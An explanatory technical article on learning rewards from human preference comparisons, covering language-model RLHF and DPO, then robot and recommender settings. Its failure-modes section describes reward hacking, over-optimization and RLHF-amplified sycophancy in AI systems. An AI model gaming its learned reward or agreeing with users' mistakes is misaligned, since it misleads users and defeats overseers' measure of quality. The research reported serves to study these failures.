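# Human preference feedback for robots and recommender systems: what carries over from language models and what fails

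## How preference feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgments of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy chooses the system's actions, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Somebody has to write the reward function first, which is manageable for a simulated walking figure. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe, which adds a term for survival to a term for forward movement and subtracts a penalty for effort. Nobody has a comparable recipe for a helpful answer, a comfortable lane change or an evening of well-chosen videos. RLHF replaces the hand-written function with a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments to predict how good an output is.

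*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from comparisons between behaviours to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Its modern form first worked in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. Language models later made it famous, and their version is the easiest one for learning the method's parts because it is the best documented.

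### The standard procedure

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3, which only continued text, to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Most later work starts from their method.

Training begins with supervised imitation. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce similar answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting policy already behaves sensibly most of the time, and it provides the fixed reference point that the last step needs.

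The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, each showing which of two answers the contractor judged better. Researchers could instead ask for ratings, which score one output at a time, but they usually train on relative judgments, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's continually updated book on RLHF. Lambert explains that people are asked to judge answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. He also cautions that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown and that all of them may be wrong, a problem that will matter for robots.

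The third step fits the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed its final layer and had it output a single number r for each prompt and answer. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

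loss = −ln P(the output the rater chose)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same figures. Only differences count, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

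In the last step the policy trains against the reward model, and no human takes part. The policy writes an answer to a prompt (31,000 prompts in this case, with no labels attached), the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization or PPO, shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Left alone, this would carry the policy into strange text that the reward model never met in training and scores badly. The objective therefore includes a deduction for drift:

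reward model's score − β × ln(probability of the answer under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

The deduction is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. If β is 0.1 and the policy is now ten times as likely to give an answer as it was at the start, 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, is subtracted from that answer's score.

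The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Teams can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. Lambert considers this new data important because each model phrases things differently and a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it was trained on. He acknowledges that there is little public evidence for this.

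Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, leaves out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that, under the objective with the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A policy therefore implies a reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for the answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. This gives the same loss as above, with β times the log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores, and ordinary supervised training can minimize it on a fixed file of comparisons. The policy never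 has to produce an output during training, which is attractive for a machine whose outputs are expensive or dangerous to produce. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

### Failures known from language models

The reward model only estimates quality, and the last step of the procedure searches for outputs that it scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the thing it was meant to measure. Over-optimization is the same problem tracked over the course of training. As the model is optimized further against the reward model, true quality improves, levels off and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

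Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve. Real raters would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its "gold" scores labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized against the small models and watched the gold score. They did so by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n followed

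gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the second d becomes log d. Bigger reward models and more comparisons pushed the gold score higher, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than guessing. The most uncomfortable finding concerned the KL penalty. It did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from the start; it acted like stopping early. The authors warn that this result may depend on their settings. DPO does not escape either: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the stand-in for true quality.

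What Gao and colleagues could not pin down was how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. In their mathematical model, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. Drift beyond roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons buys nothing and invites over-optimization. Collecting more data helps, but slowly: from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range of their experiments, √(ln M) grows by about 40%. The fit to the measured peaks was very close (R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model,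 against 0.571 for a straight line), although a plain logarithm did almost as well at 0.990, so for that model the data do not settle the exact shape. The labels again came from a large model and not from people. The team also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule of thumb still awaits a test under working conditions.

The best-known effect of over-optimization in language models is longer answers. Length bias is the tendency of reward models to favour longer answers whatever their content, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes it to raters who, perhaps without noticing, mistake length for thoroughness. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found in three settings that most of the improvement in reward came from longer outputs, and that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the benefit of RLHF over supervised training.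 Later work has reduced the bias but not eliminated it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of roughly 0.27 to 0.47, including in models whose training was meant to remove the bias. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because people often do want the fuller answer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes. Nobody knows what the correlation would be for a perfectly accurate reward model, so the correlation alone cannot show how much of the preference for length is error.

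Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is false or reflects poor judgment. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of it. Researchers had already found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, other qualities being equal. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this preference passes into the policy. When optimization is light, the change in how often the policy agrees is proportional to the covariance between agreement and reward across the starting model's answers. If agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, agreement becomes more common. The increase is largest where the starting model's answers are split between the two, and close to zero where it nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

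They then tested real reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because the model wrote these answers on instruction, the percentage need not match what users meet in practice. The theorem holds for any trait of an output that can be given a bounded score, not just agreement, so it is also useful well outside language. Training will make a robot's habit or a property of videos more common if, among the outputs the policy already produces, that trait goes together with a high learned reward.

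Finally, the raters disagree. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some groups of contractors and tested them on another, and accuracy fell modestly, from 72.4% on the familiar groups to 69.6% on the new one. Liu and colleagues still describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from rater to rater. If 73% of comparisons favour A, the Bradley-Terry formula produces the same scores whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 73% of people firmly want A and the others just as firmly want B. In the second case, a policy that always delivers A disappoints the 27% who want B every time. This may be tolerable for factual questions, but it is less so for driving style or taste in music.

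### Robots and recommenders

A robot policy receives observations, typically camera images and joint positions, and returns a motor command, often many times a second. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of what the robot observed and did, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory. Here too, training usually starts with supervised learning, in which the policy imitates recordings of people operating the robot. In newer systems, the policy is often a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

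The formal description of the task has a state (the situation), an action, a rule for how the action changes the state, and a reward at each step. The policy should maximize the sum of rewards over time. InstructGPT's training needed almost none of this, because each episode consisted of one prompt, one complete answer and one score. A robot's actions change the scene it must act in next. If it closes its gripper two centimetres short of a cup and knocks it over, its next command must deal with a cup lying on its side.

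A recommender chooses items for a user from a catalogue that may hold millions. Scoring every item with a large model on every visit would take too long, so recommenders usually work in two stages. Candidate retrieval uses a fast, rough method to cut the catalogue to hundreds or thousands of items. Ranking then uses a slower model to predict how the user would react to each candidate (a click, a like, minutes watched), combines the predictions into one score and shows the highest-scoring items. Recorded reactions like these are called engagement signals. Platforms supplement them with satisfaction surveys, which ask short questions about an item the user has just seen. Much of the training uses logged data, which records what earlier versions of the system showed and what people did next.

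All three kinds of system can use a learned reward, but they differ in who supplies the judgment. InstructGPT's contractors had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues admit that a contractor could misread what the user wanted. With a robot, the judge may be an engineer, a hired rater watching video or the person in the passenger seat. With a recommender, it is nearly always the user, which removes the misreading but may introduce another bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet tested, that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people favour what they already believe. A recommender that learns from its own users' reactions has a similar arrangement.

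Judges also differ in how much of the output they see. A rater of text can read the whole answer, even if its facts are hard to check. A video clip shows a robot's movement from only one angle and doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezed. A user who clicks on a recommendation has seen a title and a picture, but not the item itself or the effect of a year of such items.

Rollouts, which are runs of the current policy to see what it does, are also harder to collect for robots and recommenders than for language models. A language model's rollout takes only computing time, and Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. At half a minute per attempt, a single robot would need more than 68 hours for 8,192 attempts at one task, not counting the time to put the objects back, and some of the failures would break things. Simulation reduces the time and damage, but it is only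 as good as its physics. A recommender's rollout takes up a real person's attention, and it can't be repeated under the same conditions because that person has already seen the page.

The last difference is that a click log usually records reactions only to what the system showed, not to what it might have shown instead. An item that retrieval left out has no reaction at all, and an unclicked item on a page of ten may be one the user rejected or one the user never scrolled down to. In a preference comparison, by contrast, the rater sees both outputs, and the Bradley-Terry loss needs both. Raters can compare two robot clips in the same way.

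## Learning a reward from comparisons of robot movement

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its modern form. The team, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train machines on tasks that people can judge but can neither demonstrate nor specify with a reward function. For instance, nobody can show a robot with a very inhuman body how to walk, but most people can tell whether it is walking or stumbling. Researchers had already trained machines from comparisons, but on a small scale. The closest earlier systems handled movements with four degrees of freedom (independent directions of motion) and scored them on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network as the reward model and worked with video games and simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom.

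A policy trained from scratch may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people could practically watch and score. The reward model scored the policies' behavior in place of people, who judged less than 1% of it.

### Three processes at once

Training used three processes that ran in parallel, without waiting for one another. The first ran the policy in the simulator and used reinforcement learning to increase the reward predicted by the current reward model. The second sent pairs of clips from the policy's trajectories to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward model to the person's answers and passed the new version to the first process. InstructGPT instead finishes training a reward model before it starts training the policy against it.

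The rater watched two clips, each one to two seconds long and usually starting from different situations, and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer.

The reward model for robot movement gave a number to every time step, based on what the robot observed and did, whereas InstructGPT's gives one number to a whole answer. A clip's score was the sum of the numbers for its steps. The Bradley-Terry formula then turned the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that clip A is preferred to clip B, as it does for written answers.

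The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. If a clip has 30 steps and each step of A earns 0.1 more than the matching step of B, the scores differ by 3 and the formula gives A a 95% chance of being preferred. Raters don't say which moment decided their choice, so that information has to come from many comparisons. A movement that keeps appearing in preferred clips ends up with a high reward.

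The plain formula has a weakness when the answer is obvious. As the gap between the scores grows, the predicted chance of a mistake shrinks to zero, but people go on pressing the wrong key now and then however clear the case. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers fall on each clip, which gives

P(the rater chooses A) = 0.9 × P(A preferred to B) + 0.05

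For a score gap of 5, the plain formula predicts that the rater will choose the higher-scoring clip 99% of the time, and the adjusted one predicts 94%. The adjusted prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. The change matters most when a rater picks the lower-scoring clip. At a gap of 5, the loss for that answer is 5.0 under the plain formula and 2.9 under the adjusted one. At a gap of 10, the losses are 10.0 and 3.0, so an accidental answer can no longer distort the reward model much.

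The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, and the policy received the average of their normalized outputs as its reward. The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show raters. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict the rater's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed the untrained policy, and raters received new comparisons less often as training went on.

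The reward kept changing while the policy learned, so the researchers wanted algorithms that could tolerate this. They used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games, rather than the PPO that InstructGPT later used. They also didn't use a KL penalty like InstructGPT's. The policy started from random weights, so it had no sensible starting behaviour to stay close to. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, but not how far the policy drifts in total.

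### Results on simulated robots and games

The main robot experiments used eight standard tasks in a physics simulator, from keeping a pendulum upright to making a four-legged figure called Ant run. These tasks come with reward functions, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure success. They first removed the penalties for strong motor torques, which raters could not have seen. They also let episodes continue after the robot fell over, because ending them early would have given the policy information about the goal that did not come from human feedback.

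Contractors followed short written rules. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the distances were about equal, the clip in which it was higher. Because these rules mostly defined good walking in advance, the experiment tested whether comparisons can train a policy toward a known goal. It did not test whether untrained raters have good judgment about walking.

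With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. The team also ran the method with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as these synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, where they did clearly better. Raters on Ant had instructions to put standing upright first, and this guided learning more effectively than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success.

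Seven Atari games proved harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. On Pong and BeamRider, training on 3,300 synthetic answers matched or came close to training on the real score, but on Breakout and Space Invaders synthetic answers never did as well. Human answers often worked only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suspect this was due to labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which contractors worked. On Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, training on human feedback beat training on the real score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the real score gives it little to learn from, whereas the raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

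The researchers then taught behaviours that had no reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. A two-legged figure learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300.

These results are well known, but the evidence for them is limited. Each curve for synthetic answers averages several runs, while each curve for human answers shows a single run, so any difference between the two on a given task, including Ant, may be partly luck. An author supplied the answers for two of the eight robot tasks, and the authors did all the judging for the new behaviours. They know how the algorithm works, so their answers may well be more useful to it than a contractor's. The evidence that non-experts can give good enough answers comes from the other six robot tasks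 and the games.

### Clip length and the choice of questions

Christiano and colleagues also tested their system by removing one component at a time and retraining with synthetic answers. Clip length made a large difference on the robot tasks. The method would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and the best length depended on the raters' time. People need a while just to understand a scene, but beyond a certain clip length, the time they take grows in proportion to the clip. The team chose the shortest length in that range. Akrour and colleagues, whose earlier method was the closest model for this one, had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the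 human time.

Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The researchers call their measure a crude approximation and do not explain the failures. One plausible reason is that three networks with a few hundred answers between them disagree most about very unusual clips, which provide little information about the behaviour the policy is moving towards.

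In another variant, the reward model learned from perfect ratings, the true total reward of each clip, instead of comparisons. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks. Rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, and a network has more trouble predicting the exact total than predicting which of two totals is larger. On the games, neither approach was consistently better. The experiment tested only what a network can learn from each kind of answer, whereas the team had chosen comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent with them than with scores.

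The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When they all came from the start of training, the reward model was trained only on the agent's clumsy early behaviour and scored later behaviour inaccurately. In Pong, this sometimes led to very long rallies.

### Making better use of each answer

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost roughly $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit. That is reasonable for a single task in a simulator, but a household robot would need a reward for every task it performs, and tasks that involve handling objects tend to need more comparisons. Much of the later research has tried to reduce the number needed.

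Active querying means choosing the questions whose answers should improve the reward model most. An answer with two options carries at most one bit of information. If the reward model already gives one clip a 99% chance of being preferred, the answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average. An unpredictable answer is not always useful either. If two reward models both give clip A a 50% chance, the clips may be equally good, and the answer cannot show which model is better. If one model gives A 90% and the other 10%, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of evidence about which to trust. Choosing comparisons on which reward models disagree roughly follows this reasoning. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to calculate the expected value of each answer, but left that to later work.

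Roboticists were working on the same problem, and in 2017 Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues published *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. In 2020 Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues combined active querying with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. A system needs that measure to decide what to ask next.

TRPO and A2C learn from a batch of rollouts and then discard it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses an off-policy algorithm, which stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. With a learned reward, the stored scores go out of date because they come from earlier versions of the reward model. PEBBLE relabels the old experience with the current reward model, so a few new answers from raters change what the policy learns from its entire history. PEBBLE also lets the robot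 explore without any reward before the questions begin, so the first raters should not have to choose between two clips of aimless movement.

Later work has adopted relabelling. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), for example, rescores the whole buffer whenever its reward changes. But learning from feedback still takes many labels. The methods tested against *CoRe* include three that learn from a model's comparisons or ratings. On seven simulated tasks with rigid objects, these three used between 4,900 and 21,000 labels per task, many times the 700 that had been enough for Hopper. On three tasks with cloth, rope and water, they used between 500 and 4,100.

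### Reward models for many robots and tasks

A reward model like those from 2017 covers one task on one robot body, so each new task requires new comparisons. In 2026, two projects released reward models intended for any robot arm and any instruction. Both start from a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that takes images or video together with text. Each reward model takes a video of an attempt and the instruction the robot was given, and estimates how well the attempt went.

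*RoboReward* (2026) trained models on about 45,000 trajectories to score a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Recordings of robots mostly show successes, so the project created examples of failure by changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot picking up a cup becomes a failed attempt at opening a drawer. The project also produced a benchmark of real-robot rollouts with human-checked labels. The RoboReward model with 8 billion parameters was the most accurate overall of the 22 models tested on it, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. More accurate rewards also led to better policies, both in simulation and on real robots. However, the accuracy of current models still varies widely between robots and scenes, and even small errors in the reward can affect what the policy learns.

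Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBOMETER* that ratings suit successes better than failures. In a recording of a success, one can assume that progress rises steadily from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. But if a robot lifts a marker, drops it and tries to grasp it again, no such rule gives the right progress value for each frame. A comparison avoids this problem because it only requires ranking the failed attempt below a successful one.

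Their training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with simulations and videos of people in kitchens. The total overstates the number of separate events, since it can count several camera views of one run and the parts of a long task separately. One source supplied 34,098 recordings that became 216,911 trajectories. The team did not ask anyone to compare them. It constructed pairs in which the better video was already known:

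- a successful attempt and a failed one, or a more complete attempt and a less complete one, at the same task
- a video that matches the instruction and a video of some other task
- a successful recording and a copy that partly runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work

Human judgment enters indirectly, through the success labels and progress scores that came with some of the source data.

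Robometer, a network with 4 billion parameters, learns to predict which of two videos is better, how far the task has progressed at each frame of the first video, and whether the task is complete. It always receives eight frames per video, so it cannot use a recording's length as a sign of quality, as language-model rewards with a length bias do. When Robometer is used to train a policy, it receives one video and its progress estimate serves as the reward, so the purpose of the comparisons is to improve that estimate.

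Liang and colleagues also dropped the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares two clips only after each has been scored separately. Robometer instead processes both videos together before predicting the preference.

For the main test, the team recorded failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same tasks in three laboratories, using scenes absent from the training data of all the compared models. (The paper's main text reports 976 trajectories, but its appendix reports 571.) They scored each reward with Kendall's tau, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of incorrectly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean it ordered 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47, and a method that prompts GPT-5 mini to estimate progress scored 0.19.

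Comparisons explain much of Robometer's lead. Trained on progress alone, the model scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Replacing the joint judgment with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered the score to about 0.33. Robometer still reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so its larger dataset does not fully explain its lead. The ranking of the two projects is uncertain, though, because each did better than the other on the test its own team built. RoboReward's larger model won on RoboReward's benchmark but did slightly worse than RoboReward's smaller model on Robometer's.

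The team also used Robometer to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on a real robot arm. In at most 45 minutes of training on a single-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the reward. Each result comes from 20 test attempts (17 successes versus 11), so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Success detection was automatic, but a person still had to put the objects back between attempts.

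These results don't directly measure how often Robometer would agree with a human rater. The score of 0.64 measures agreement with the recordings' quality labels, which mark each attempt as failed, partly successful or successful. The ranking test doesn't include pairs of successful attempts where one is smoother or more careful, and choosing between those is harder than telling failure, partial success and success apart. RoboReward's benchmark is closer to a check against people because people verified its labels, but those labels also describe how much of the task the robot completed.

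### Vision-language models as judges

A general-purpose vision-language model can also replace the rater. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues showed such a model two images from the robot's attempts and a description of the goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a reward model on the answers in the usual way. Ni and colleagues explain that asking for comparisons avoids the noisy results of asking the model for a score directly.

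Ni and colleagues replaced the single images with short clips. Their judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the task description, pictures of the scene at the start and at completion, and three frames from each of two clips. It first described what had changed from frame to frame, then chose one clip or neither, and estimated how complete the task was in each frame. They trained the reward model on these choices with the usual comparison loss. A comparison doesn't show which moment mattered. To help with this, they added a second term to the loss that moved each frame's reward towards its estimated share of the progress.

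The researchers counted the judge as right when it preferred the clip in which the task was further along. Over ten simulated tasks, it was right in 51.5% of cases and wrong in 15.0%, and it gave no preference in 33.5%. When it gave a preference, it was right 77% of the time. With single images, it was right 73% of the time and abstained more often. The 23% error rate for clips is higher than the 5% that the 2017 formula allows for on clear-cut pairs, although many of these pairs were probably close.

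The 77% measures how often Gemini's answers matched the state of the task in the simulator, whereas the similar 73% for InstructGPT measures how often its contractors agreed with one another about which answer was better. No human judged the clips that Gemini compared. The prompt also limited the comparison to how far the task had progressed. The researchers made the robot arm transparent to keep Gemini from misreading the images, which therefore showed a drawer sliding open with nothing pulling it. Gemini's answers could reflect whether the drawer was open, but not whether the arm moved in a way that a person would accept.

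These labels were not enough to train good policies on every task. CoRe therefore adds a second reward, a short program that another language model writes from the task description. The system generates several candidate programs and keeps the one that agrees best with the judge's preferences. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs, for each reward alone and for both together.

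| Task | Reward learned from the judge's comparisons | Reward written as code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 94.0% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| Hammer a nail | 49.3% | 54.0% | 98.0% |
| Insert a peg | 36.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Press a button | 8.7% | 59.3% | 100% |

Across seven rigid-object tasks, the combination succeeded 99.0% of the time with 500 labels per task, while RL-VLM-F succeeded 56.8% of the time with 5,000. Ni and colleagues compare their result with a "human" level of 99.3%, but this is the average for the benchmark's hand-written reward, not for a policy trained on human feedback. They also trained policies in simulations matched to a real workbench and ran them on a physical arm without further training. The arm opened a drawer in 90% of 20 attempts, turned a dial in 70% and hammered a nail in 80%.

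A complete training run cost an average of 37 cents in model fees. At that price there is less reason to choose questions carefully, and Ni and colleagues drew them at random. Better judges help a limited amount. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer Gemini 3 Flash raised the success rate of the comparison-based reward on the hammer task from 49.3% to 62.6%, at six times the cost. One small open model, Video-LLaVA-7B, could not produce usable labels.

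Some qualities of movement, such as how exactly a walking robot keeps to a set speed, are hard to judge from video. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead gave a language model numerical records of a simulated four-legged robot. The model compared each pair of gaits separately on speed tracking, stability and smoothness, because a single verdict would force it to weigh speed against steadiness in some unstated way. It made each comparison several times, and the researchers used the majority answers to train a reward model with one output per criterion, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

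Chen and colleagues report that on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, the resulting policies matched or outperformed those trained on an expert's reward function with ten hand-tuned terms. They measured how closely the robot followed the commanded speed and turning rate, so the result is little evidence of whether people would prefer its gait. The method also still relies on an engineer to balance speed, stability and smoothness, which a human rater does with every choice between two clips. The final reward is a weighted sum of the three outputs, and the researchers set the weights by hand at 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability, and 0.1 for smoothness on easy ground or 0.25 on stairs and obstacles.

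## What people can and cannot judge about a robot's movement

A reward model fitted to comparisons can only learn what the comparisons contain. People who judge a robot's movement make random mistakes, as raters of text do, and collecting more answers averages these out. More answers don't fix errors that arise because every rater missed the same thing, or because the raters were answering a different question from the one the formula assumes.

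### What a clip leaves out

Motor torque is the clearest example of something people cannot judge from video. Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalties, which made their experiment fair, but engineers had included those penalties for a reason. Two gaits can look alike on screen while one strains the motors much more. If raters choose between them more or less at random, the learned reward will not favour the gentler gait, and adding more raters would not help. Anyone who cares about wear or battery life still has to write a torque penalty by hand.

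The camera angle and the length of the clip hide things too. The 2017 instructions warned contractors that they would often have to answer "can't tell" on the pendulum task because the pendulum was off the side of the screen. For the Atari games, contractors first had to play each game for five minutes, since short clips often don't show what a game is about. Even so, the policy trained on their Qbert answers never got past the first level. The instructions also told contractors to treat a clip that began just after the player died as average play, but to treat a clip that might include even one frame of the death as definitely bad. Two clips cut a moment apart could therefore get very different ratings.

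Attention and consistency are easier to improve. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 paid crowd workers who had never worked on robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips from dozens of tasks. They checked the procedure on one task, a left turn in a driving simulator, using 300 clips that experts had labelled. Some workers saw only a description of the task. Others also saw five examples that an expert had labelled and explained. In a third condition, the researchers also mixed in questions with known answers and discarded the labels of workers who did badly on them. Agreement with the experts rose at each step, reaching 98%.

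That is far above the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the high agreement comes from the filter, which removes people who disagree with the experts. The result does show that untrained people can learn to apply someone else's criteria to a short clip, but it provides little evidence of which criteria they would have chosen themselves.

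### Scripted raters and real ones

Most experiments in this field use a scripted teacher instead of human raters. Christiano and colleagues, for example, generated their synthetic answers with a program that added up the true reward in each clip. Scripted teachers cost nothing and answer instantly, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. They also use exact values of quantities that no viewer can see, and they make no errors from lapses in attention.

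Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made scripted teachers worse on purpose. Their benchmark has six of them:

- one that always prefers the clip with the higher total
- one that chooses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that close pairs come out almost at random
- one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the case
- a short-sighted one that remembers the end of the clip best
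- one that skips a pair if neither clip shows anything worthwhile
- one that answers "tie" if the totals are close

The short-sighted teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between that reward and the end of the clip, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method with these teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. Both methods learned fairly efficiently when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the two teachers that gave some wrong answers at random. The teachers that skipped comparisons or declared ties did no such damage, and on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they were more useful than the one that always picked the better clip. This may be because a forced choice between two nearly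 equal clips, though correct, trains the reward model to separate clips that hardly differ.

The 2017 method already allowed for random answers, which might help it cope with a 10% error rate. Lee and colleagues tested a related correction, which barely helped. They softened each label, so that a choice of clip A counted as 95% for A and 5% for B. The 2017 formula softens the prediction instead, which gives stronger protection. When a rater picks the wrong clip at a score gap of 10, softening the label lowers the loss only from 10.0 to 9.5, whereas the 2017 formula lowers it to 3.0. The test therefore doesn't show how well the original correction works.

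Each of B-Pref's imperfect simulated teachers departs from the ideal in only one way. The short-sighted one consistently undervalues the start of a clip, but like the others it judges by the task's true reward. People may have several faults at once, and they may all overlook a part of the reward that doesn't show on video. Replacing the simulated teachers with people would directly show how much this matters.

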